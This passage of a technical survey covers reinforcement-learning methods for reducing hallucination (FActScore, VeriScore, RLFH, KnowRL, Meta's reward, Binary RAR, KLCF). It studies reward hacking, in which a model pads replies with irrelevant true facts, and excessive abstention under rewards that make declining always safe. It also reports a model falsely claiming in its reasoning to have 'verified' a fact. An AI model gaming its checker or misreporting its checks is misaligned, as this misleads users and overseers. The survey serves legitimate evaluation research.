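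He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and on factual questions from HotpotQA, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% and its precision from 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL's reward or Wu and colleagues' method hardly changed as the target rose. When told to answer every question, He and colleagues' model was about as accurate as one trained on correctness alone, so it had lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

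This counters the claim that one model can't follow different targets, though the smaller model still fell short of the strictest one. RLCR, a closer competitor, was tested with an external rule that discards answers whose stated confidence is below the target. Across all the test questions pooled, it scored higher than He and colleagues' method on the smaller model and lower on the 30-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues' method can also follow finer instructions than the RLCR model they tested, which stated its confidence only in steps of 10%.

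The larger model still did poorly on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, it knew about 8% of the answers, and its precision fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. With right and wrong answers weighted by the target, it scored −0.132, compared with −0.309 for a model trained on correctness alone. The training had helped, but declining every question would have scored 0. He et al. point out that errors on this test mostly reflect missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence control can help. But users most need a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge, and a model that can answer only 8% of the questions could avoid most of its mistakes by declining to answer.

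## Checking long answers claim by claim

The scoring rules above assume a short answer that a checker can mark right or wrong. If someone asks for a biography of Adam Kalai instead of his birthday, there is no answer key, because thousands of different paragraphs would do. A model's paragraph also usually mixes true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 35 separate facts in the average biography by ChatGPT. Grading each sentence doesn't solve the problem, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

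A long answer can be checked by splitting it into claims, retrieving evidence for each one, judging each claim against its evidence, and combining the verdicts into a score. This score can distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is mostly invented, while a checker that passes or fails the whole paragraph gives both a zero. The section on whole-answer verdicts covers methods that accept this loss of detail.

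### One biography through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes this about Mary I of England, whom Min and colleagues also use as an example:

> Mary I became Queen of England and Ireland in July 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon. Her half-brother, Edward VI, became king in 1547. His reign was a humiliating time for her.

A language model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A search program finds passages about each claim, in this case from Wikipedia. A language model then labels each claim by whether the passages support it.

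| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary I became Queen of England. | Supported |
| Mary I became Queen of Ireland. | Supported |
| Mary I became queen in July 1553. | Supported |
| Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII. | Supported |
| Mary I was the daughter of Catherine of Aragon. | Supported |
| Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's second wife. | Not supported, since she was his first |
| Edward VI was Mary I's half-brother. | Supported |
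| Edward VI became king in 1547. | Supported |
| Edward VI's reign was a humiliating time for Mary I. | Not supported, since this is an opinion |

Seven of the nine claims pass, so the biography's factual precision is about 78%. FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is the average of this share over many replies. If a model answers $n$ prompts, and the knowledge source supports $F_i$ of the $T_i$ claims in reply $i$, the score is

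$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i}{T_i}$$

Every claim in a reply has the same weight, however trivial. The average leaves out replies in which the model declines to answer.

Min and colleagues first had people check biographies of 183 people claim by claim, which cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography, so a model could raise its score by stopping early.

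Automated checking works only if the judge is given source text. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims from memory, it estimated a score of 82.1%, almost double the human figure. With Wikipedia passages, its estimate was 47.6%. The best automatic method for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but these scores are averages over many biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A training reward depends on the score of each individual reply, where errors cancel out less.

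FActScore also doesn't measure what a reply leaves out. The biography above doesn't explain how Mary came to the throne after her father had excluded her from the succession, and checking the claims it does make can't reveal that omission. Min and colleagues found that two families of open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had nearly the same factual precision at the same size, but Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims and Alpaca's about 17. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate alongside the score.

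### What SAFE and VeriScore changed

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the method beyond biographies. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, which keeps the evidence up to date, as Bang and colleagues note. It also rewrites claims to make sense on their own, for example by changing "she" to "Mary I", and discards claims it classifies as irrelevant. The source of evidence may matter less than one would expect. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google Search with a Wikipedia search, and the resulting counts per reply correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

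Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both methods try to verify everything, including opinions, advice and jokes. SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details that identify it. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

VeriScore would drop the sentence about humiliation from Mary's biography. It might also keep her parentage as one claim, "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and his second wife, Catherine of Aragon", which would count as false because one part is wrong. If the other two sentences yield three true claims, factual precision is three out of four, or 75%. The score therefore depends partly on how finely a method divides the text, and scores from different methods are not comparable.

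To penalise answers that are too short, Song and colleagues use a score from SAFE called F1@K. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, it combines precision $P = F/T$ with an estimate of recall, $R = \min(F/K, 1)$:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$K$ is the number of claims a reader might expect. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims across all the models' replies to similar questions. If $K$ is 6, Mary's biography has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.6.

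In VeriScore, Song and colleagues label a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When annotators compared 320 claims with up to ten search results each, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8% and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim or because the claim was too vague. A reward built on VeriScore therefore penalises true statements that a quick search fails to confirm, and so favours well-documented facts over obscure ones.

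VeriScore is still used with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

### From scores to preference pairs

Researchers first trained on these scores offline. Tian et al. (2023) had a model write several replies to the same prompt, scored them with FActScore, and used the more factual reply as the preferred one in DPO. FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) also built pairs from factuality scores, but for a wider range of questions. Because the pairs are fixed, the checker runs once, before training, so it can be slow.

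Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, reran Tian et al.'s approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a comparison for their own method. With DPO, average FActScore over three test sets rose only from 63.9% to 64.5%. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached 65.3%, but the number of supported facts in a biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7. Tian et al. might have tuned the method better than a competitor did. But training on precision often shortens answers, as it did here, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims.

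### RLFH: a reward at the end of each claim

Wen, Lou and colleagues call their method RLFH, short for reinforcement learning for hallucination. It rewards or penalises the tokens where individual claims end, rather than giving the whole reply a single score. True sentences are therefore penalised less for a false sentence nearby.

The model being trained also checks its own answers. It answers a question, splits its reply into sentences and then into claims, and compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It labels a claim "vague" when the passages don't settle whether it is true. The model also rates each claim from 1 to 5 for informativeness. A text-matching program then finds the token where the claim ends in the reply and attaches the reward to it. PPO then trains the model on these rewards.

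| Verdict on the claim | Value for Llama-3.1-8B | Value for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Correct, but hedged | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Vague | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, but hedged | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | −2.2 | −1.7 |

The program multiplies this value by a weight that grows with informativeness, so an error in a central claim costs more than one in a side remark. If these were the only rewards, the model would do best by saying almost nothing. Each sentence therefore earns a further reward for the information in it, whether or not that information is true:

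$$r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\Big(1 + \max\big(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum_i g_i\big)\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight of claim $i$ in the sentence. A claim rated 4 has a weight of 1, and a sentence with one such claim gets $1.2\log 2$, about 0.83, for informativeness. With the Llama values, the sentence's total reward is 1.03 if the claim is correct and −1.37 if it is wrong. Leaving the sentence out gives 0, so writing it raises the expected reward when the claim is more than 57% likely to be right. With the Qwen values, the threshold is about 40%. A second such claim in the same sentence adds only 0.49 for informativeness, so with the Llama values it must be at least 71% likely to be right to be worth including. These are again abstention thresholds, but they apply to each claim instead of the whole answer.

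Training used 10,000 questions from HotpotQA. Llama's FActScore on held-out questions from the same set rose from 65.2% to 71.4%, and the number of correct claims per reply rose from 4.6 to 6.2. On biographies, which were not in the training data, its score rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. Qwen's score on biographies rose from 46.7% to 52.3%, but the model answered 59% of requests, down from 73%. Since FActScore excludes declined requests, part of Qwen's improvement may come from declining to write about obscure people.

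Wen, Lou and colleagues also tested whether the placement of the reward matters. The table gives the average score over the three test sets.

| Where the reward goes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No RLFH training | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| One sum for the whole reply | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| End of each sentence | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| End of each claim | 68.6% | 66.8% |

The best evidence for the method is that finer rewards did better on both models. The evidence for letting the model judge itself is weaker. Llama scored 68.6% with itself as the judge and 67.5% with a frozen copy of the original model, and the choice made no difference for Qwen. When other models judged Llama, the number of correct claims in its biographies fell from about 18 to fewer than 7, although their FActScore still rose. Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model grading itself might approve its own errors. The retrieved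 passages limit this risk because the model doesn't have to rely on its memory.

### KnowRL: checking the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, point out that rewarding the final answer can reinforce invented steps that happen to lead to the right result. Their method therefore uses GPT-4o-mini to split the working into claims and compare them with Wikipedia. The share of supported claims, between 0 and 1, becomes the factual reward. The model also gets 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. A further point depends on whether the reply has the required format.

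Ren and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with GRPO. The table shows how one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, did on 300 SimpleQA questions after training with different parts of the reward. The share of right answers can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Reward | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
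| Format and facts in the working | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but declining scores −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

KnowRL reduced wrong answers by 20.3 percentage points, and abstentions rose by the same amount. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training. The scores for the final answer explain most of the change. A correct answer earned 2, declining earned 1, and a wrong answer earned −1, so the model should answer only when it is at least 67% likely to be right. A model that knows about 2% of the answers should therefore decline nearly every question. When declining received the same score as an error, the improvement disappeared.

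The check on the model's working contributed little. Without the reward for the final answer, it led to more wrong answers than the format reward alone. Added to the other two rewards, it lowered the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by three percentage points, or nine questions. On a Chinese version of the test, the model trained without the check answered 41.0% of the questions wrong, compared with 58.3% for the full method. TruthRL's reward, which doesn't look at the working, did about as well under the same training setup. With that reward, this model answered 61.0% of the questions wrong, and the other model, Skywork-OR1-7B, answered 56.0% wrong, compared with 60.3% when trained with KnowRL.

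There is better evidence for Ren and colleagues' claim that the training doesn't damage reasoning. Averaged over five runs, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 47.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and from 29.3% to 34.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Supporting the steps of an argument with facts may still be worthwhile, but SimpleQA asks for single facts that need few steps, and these models knew hardly any of them.

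### Why reasoning models need a factual reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a reasoning model to write long factual answers. The paper, mostly by researchers at Meta, first appeared in August 2025 and was revised in July 2026.

In an initial comparison, two well-known reasoning models had lower average factual precision than counterparts that answer directly, as measured by VeriScore on six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per reply than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

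GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the reasoning models' replies. DeepSeek-R1's win rate against V3 was 55.0%, and QwQ's against Qwen was 68.0%. An AI judge of general quality would therefore have favoured the models that hallucinated more. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming neglected factuality. That explanation would fit the previous section's results on correctness-only training, but they did not test it.

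### Meta's three-part reward

Their own reward for a reply $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$R(y\mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

As before, $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. The fraction is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The logarithm rewards the detail level, but each further claim adds less. The last term is $\mu$ if a judge prefers the final answer, $y_{\text{ans}}$, to the original model's answer to the same question, $y_{\text{ref}}$. Otherwise it is zero. A reply in the wrong format scores −1.

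The original model acts as the judge. It writes its own answer, then decides whether that answer or the one being scored is better. It is told to ignore factual accuracy, so the reward combines knowledge feedback on accuracy with a form of AI approval for other qualities.

They wanted a judge because a reply in their early experiments had high precision and plenty of detail but said almost nothing about the person in the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

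Three possible replies to such a question illustrate how the terms interact, with $\mu = 0.1$ and natural logarithms. The first gives only five true facts about the person. The second is long and relevant, with 30 of its 40 claims supported, and is the only one the judge prefers to the original model's answer. The third gives 50 true facts about immigration law.

| Reply | Precision term | Reward with λ = 0 | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
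|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts, all true | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Long and relevant, 30 of 40 supported | 30/41 = 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Fifty true facts about immigration law | 50/51 = 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

The detail term helps the long reply score higher than the short one, but it raises the irrelevant reply's score even more. With $\lambda$ at zero, the judge's vote can outweigh a difference of at most 0.1 in the precision term, which isn't enough to put the relevant reply ahead here. When the replies to a question have similar precision, the vote determines which of them training reinforces.

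If the judge's verdict stays the same and $\lambda = 0$, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of passing the check is above $F/(T+1)$, which is 73% for the long reply. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this threshold falls to about 65%, so adding less certain claims can also raise the expected reward.

### Making the checker fast enough

In online training, a checker has to score every new reply. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per reply, working mostly one step at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sent all the sentences to the claim extractor at once, ran the searches without waiting for each to finish, and verified the claims in batches. This cut the time to less than five seconds, a speedup of up to 30 times according to the paper. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also tries to speed up VeriScore.

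The speed came partly from hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims on 32 H100 GPUs. Training also used 32 GPUs, and generating replies used another eight. The model being trained had only 8 billion parameters.

### Results on six benchmarks

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions that resembled real users' requests but needed factual answers, such as how anti-reflective coatings work. For 3,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten replies with reasoning to each question, and supervised fine-tuning used the most precise one. GRPO used the other 4,000, with four replies per question and without dividing the advantages by the standard deviation.

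The main model uses $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so the detail term does not affect the main results. The table compares this model with the original Llama and also gives a DPO version's win rate.

| Benchmark | Factual precision, before and after | Supported claims, before and after | Win rate | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% | 47.2% |
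| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% | 33.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% | 32.5% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% | 30.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% | 35.0% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% | 37.8% |

Precision rose by 23.1 percentage points without the usual loss of detail, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the new replies on average. Precision rose most on Factory-Hard, but there GPT-4o preferred the original model's replies slightly more often.

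The DPO version was almost as precise, at 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims. Its win rate was low, 16.6 points below the main model's, but only part of that gap comes from the lack of online training. DPO's preference pairs took only precision and length into account, while the GRPO reward also included the judge's vote. A GRPO model trained on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so online training on precision accounts for about six points of the gap and the judge's vote for the other eleven.

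### What happens without the judge

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the reward. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
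| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision in the table but the worst win rate. This is reward hacking, because the model raised its score by filling its replies with true but general statements that were less relevant to the question, as in the Leon Wildes case. Someone who looked only at precision would have chosen this version.

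The judge's vote reversed the decline but lowered precision by 1.6 points. A tenfold weight on detail brought the decline back despite the vote. The choice between the two moderate versions depends on the user, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge. Some readers would accept a slightly less precise answer to get 13% more supported claims.

(The section on whole-answer verdicts reports what happened when another team trained with a VeriScore reward.)

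In the paper's sample replies about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave an annual number of emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits and correctly described the hospital's origin as an almshouse in 1736. But it also wrote filler, such as a remark that the hospital's history reflects "the evolution of psychiatric care". VeriScore ignores statements it can't verify, so such filler doesn't lower the precision score.

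The trained model's reasoning included a claim that it had "verified" the hospital's address before, although it had no search engine. Its checks are further attempts at recall. Recalling a fact again can still help if a model is less consistent about facts it doesn't know, and the examples used to produce the fine-tuning data taught this model to omit details it was unsure of.

No humans validated these results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the cost, which Min and colleagues put at about $4 per reply. They used different language models for the checks in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model had just learned the quirks of one checker. But both sets of checks follow the VeriScore procedure and count a claim as unsupported if the search results are inconclusive. Some of the 23 points may therefore come from a shift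 towards facts that are easy to find with Google, and only human fact-checkers could establish how many.

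## One verdict on the whole answer, and checks prepared before training

Checking each claim separately took dozens of GPUs in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments, and a model could raise its score with true statements that had little to do with the question. In October 2025, a different team, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a cruder reward that was meant to use less compute and be harder to exploit. In their binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, a checker compares the whole reply with a few web pages. The reward is 0 if the checker finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

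### How the check works

Much of the work happens before training. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected the prompts whose replies contained checkable facts. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google with the reply stored in the data set and saved up to ten web pages, dropping the prompt if they found fewer than three.

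During training, a keyword search selects the eight saved passages that best match the new reply. Qwen3-32B then reads the prompt, the reply and the passages in a single call. It doesn't split the reply into claims, so the system processes two to four times as many replies in the same time as one that uses VeriScore. However, pages that match the stored reply may contain nothing about a claim that only the new reply makes.

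The checker's instructions tell it to accept such a claim. A reply gets full marks for information that is missing from the passages, as long as they don't contradict it, whereas VeriScore would count the same information as unsupported. About 45% of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators checked would fail a test of support, but fewer than 3% would fail a test for contradictions. The looser test accepts true facts that are hard to find, but also made-up claims that are hard to disprove. For example, if none of the saved pages gives Adam Kalai's birthday, a reply that makes up the date "3 July" gets a reward of 1.

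The reward is very strict in another respect. The short biography of Mary I fails because it calls Catherine of Aragon Henry VIII's second wife. If the model added ten true facts about Tudor England, the biography's factual precision would rise from 78% to 89%, but the binary reward would stay at 0. Adding facts to a reply without errors doesn't raise its reward either, and each added fact might be wrong. If the pages contradict 3% of a model's claims independently, a reply with 30 claims passes about 40% of the time and a reply with ten passes about 74% of the time. The reward therefore discourages padding, but it also favours short replies.

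Training can also stall on hard prompts, because a GRPO group teaches the model nothing if all eight replies contain an error.

### Why the model still answers

"I don't know" contradicts no web page, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. This puts the abstention threshold at 100%, so the reward alone never favours a risky answer. The KL penalty keeps the model answering, and we can calculate its effect exactly in the ideal case.

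Take one prompt $x$ and define a new distribution over replies:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the training objective, the reference model cancels out:

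$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the multiplication rule from the birthday example.

With a binary reward, the rule multiplies the probability of every reply that passes by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone before rescaling. If the starting model passes with probability $p$, the share of failing replies becomes

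$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, this share goes to zero and the passing replies keep their original proportions, so the result approaches the starting model conditioned on not being wrong.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 75%, and abstains 5%. With a very small $\beta$, the wrong answers vanish and the remaining 25% scales up to 100%, so the model answers correctly 80% of the time and abstains 20%. Correct answers outnumber abstentions only because they were more common to begin with.

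This idealisation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that training reaches the best policy on every prompt. Chen and colleagues measured the actual results for Qwen3-8B on GPQA and on PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things of varying fame. The figures below follow from their error rates, abstention rates and accuracies on attempted questions. The "ideal" rows show what the rule would give if every question had the average odds.

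| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA, ideal | 70.8% | 0% | 29.2% |
| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA, ideal | 97.6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

Training sharply reduced wrong answers by replacing them with abstentions rather than correct answers. This is probably mainly because the rule applies to each question separately. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, training can strengthen correct answers on all of them. If it instead knows 20 answers and always gets the other 80 wrong, training can only strengthen "I don't know" on those 80, so the ideal result is 20 correct answers and 80 abstentions. Qwen's results look much more like the second case. When the researchers told it to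 answer every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards, so it had learned when to answer without gaining or losing many facts.

The model also tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong, as its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It had trained on WildChat conversations, not quiz questions, so the habit of abstaining partly carried over to a different kind of prompt.

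### When the KL penalty is too weak

Chen and colleagues also varied $\beta$. At 0.001, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies that rarely contradicted anything, and it won less often on AlpacaEval, a test of replies to general requests. At 0.003, its replies stayed informative.

The ideal case can't explain this, because at both values wrong answers disappear and the other replies keep their proportions. But even a slight advantage for abstaining can change those proportions. Suppose the checker has a 1% chance of rejecting a correct answer and never rejects an abstention. A correct answer then earns 0.99 on average. For the model that started with 20% correct answers and 5% abstentions, the abstention rate at the optimum rises from 20% to about 88% with $\beta = 0.003$, and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.001$. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, so these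 figures exaggerate the effect, but they show that a small penalty gives little protection against excessive abstention when abstaining is always safe.

As further protection, the researchers had a rule to stop training early if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability. They used the same tests to report how well the model had kept its skills, so the reported figures are somewhat flattering. They trained the main 8-billion-parameter model with $\beta = 0.001$, the value that failed in the comparison, and the 4-billion-parameter model with 0.003. They don't say which model the comparison used, so the safe value may depend on the model.

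### Binary RAR against other rewards

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several methods. The long-form column gives the average share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, across biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and things that come up in real conversations. The short-form column gives the average share of wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares replies, with a correction for length.

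| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7% | 61.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| AI-judge reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 60.6% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% | 59.6% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% | 62.2% |

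Binary RAR produced the fewest hallucinations, with little change in general ability. The evaluation is stricter than the reward because it requires evidence for each claim, not just an absence of contradictions. It also uses different language models. These differences make it less likely that the model merely learned to satisfy its checker.

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model filters out low-confidence claims. That seems mostly right, although similar averages don't prove that the model kept the same correct claims.

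The advantage over VeriScore is less clear than the table suggests. In long replies it is about three percentage points for this model, nearly all of it on biographies, though it is about nine points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger difference is on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore version lost almost a quarter of its win rate, well beyond the 10% limit, even though the researchers had stopped its training early. But their VeriScore reward appears to leave out the relevance vote that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to prevent this, so the comparison is with factual precision as a reward rather than with Meta's full method.

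Other variants help to show which parts of the design matter:

- Converting VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50% left it sensitive to writing style, and the quality of the replies fell.
- Rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted led the model to write correct but less relevant statements.
- Having the same checker rate the reply's factuality from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles that the checker happened to like.

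The researchers conclude that the verdict has to be binary and cover the whole reply. Their variants don't fully isolate this, because a 50% pass mark is also far more lenient than a ban on all errors. *MARCH* (2026) provides some separate support. Its zero-tolerance reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 39.8 to 59.0, compared with 51.9 for a reward based on the error rate. But most of those tests supply documents for the model to work from, so they mainly measure whether it contradicts a given text, not whether it misremembers facts.

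### The AI judge as a stand-in for approval

Of these experiments, the AI-judge version comes closest to directly testing approval against factual feedback. It used the same starting model and learning algorithm, but the reward was the judge's rating of overall quality. Long-form hallucination rose from 61.9% to 65.4% in the larger model and from 66.2% to 68.1% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Short-form hallucination fell slightly in both. In one example, when the researchers corrected a factual error in a reply, the judge raised its score by only 0.1 because it gave more weight to elaborate detail.

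The increases are modest, and they come from one training run per model. Training on the judge's reward also raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate, a measure of approval, by only 0.3 points. Still, the factual rewards removed a large part of the hallucination, while training for general quality left most of it in place and added some.

The judge was a language model that scored every reply under a fixed instruction, so this is not a test of user ratings. Users rate few replies, and their needs, moods and mistaken beliefs affect their ratings. They might reward flattery that an AI judge ignores, or punish an error that affects their work. A reward model fitted to human choices could also behave differently from a language model asked for a score. Testing user approval directly would require training two copies of the same model, one on real user ratings and the other on fact checks, then comparing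 their errors.

### KLCF: a checklist and a truthfulness model

Binary RAR still puts documents in front of a checker for every reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, removed documents from the training loop. Their method, which they developed at the Chinese company Baidu and call KLCF, prepares two tools beforehand:

1. The base model, which has only been through pretraining, answers each training question eight times.
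2. Another model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
3. Qwen2.5-72B compares each claim with Wikipedia passages and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for the question, with about 11 items on average for the 14-billion-parameter model.
5. Supported and refuted claims together train a truthfulness model, which estimates from memory whether a claim is true.

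An item on the checklist combines both senses of knowledge feedback. The model produced it at least once in eight attempts, and Wikipedia supports it.

During reinforcement learning, a small checker compares the reply with the checklist and counts the items it states correctly ($C$), contradicts ($X$) or leaves out ($M$). The truthfulness model scores each claim in the reply between 0 and 1, and $\bar{s}$ is the average. The factual part of the reward, with the weights that worked best, is

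$$R = \tfrac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M} + \tfrac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X} + \tfrac12\,\bar{s}$$

If a reply covers seven of 11 items, contradicts one, omits three and has an average truthfulness of 0.8, it scores about 0.78. Smaller terms reward readable prose and the right format, and penalise excessive length.

Under KLCF, a reply that says only "I don't know" contains no claims and gets 0 on all three factual terms. Declining never earns more factual reward than attempting an answer, whereas under Binary RAR it never scores less. KLCF therefore doesn't need a KL penalty to keep the model answering, and Li and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their main runs. But the method gives the model no incentive to decline questions it knows almost nothing about.

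They trained Qwen2.5-14B from its base version. LongWiki asks questions based on Wikipedia pages and measures recall as the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32. GPT-4.1 judged the win rate by comparing each model's LongFact replies with the base model's for factuality and completeness.

| Factual reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
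| No training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Both (KLCF) | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

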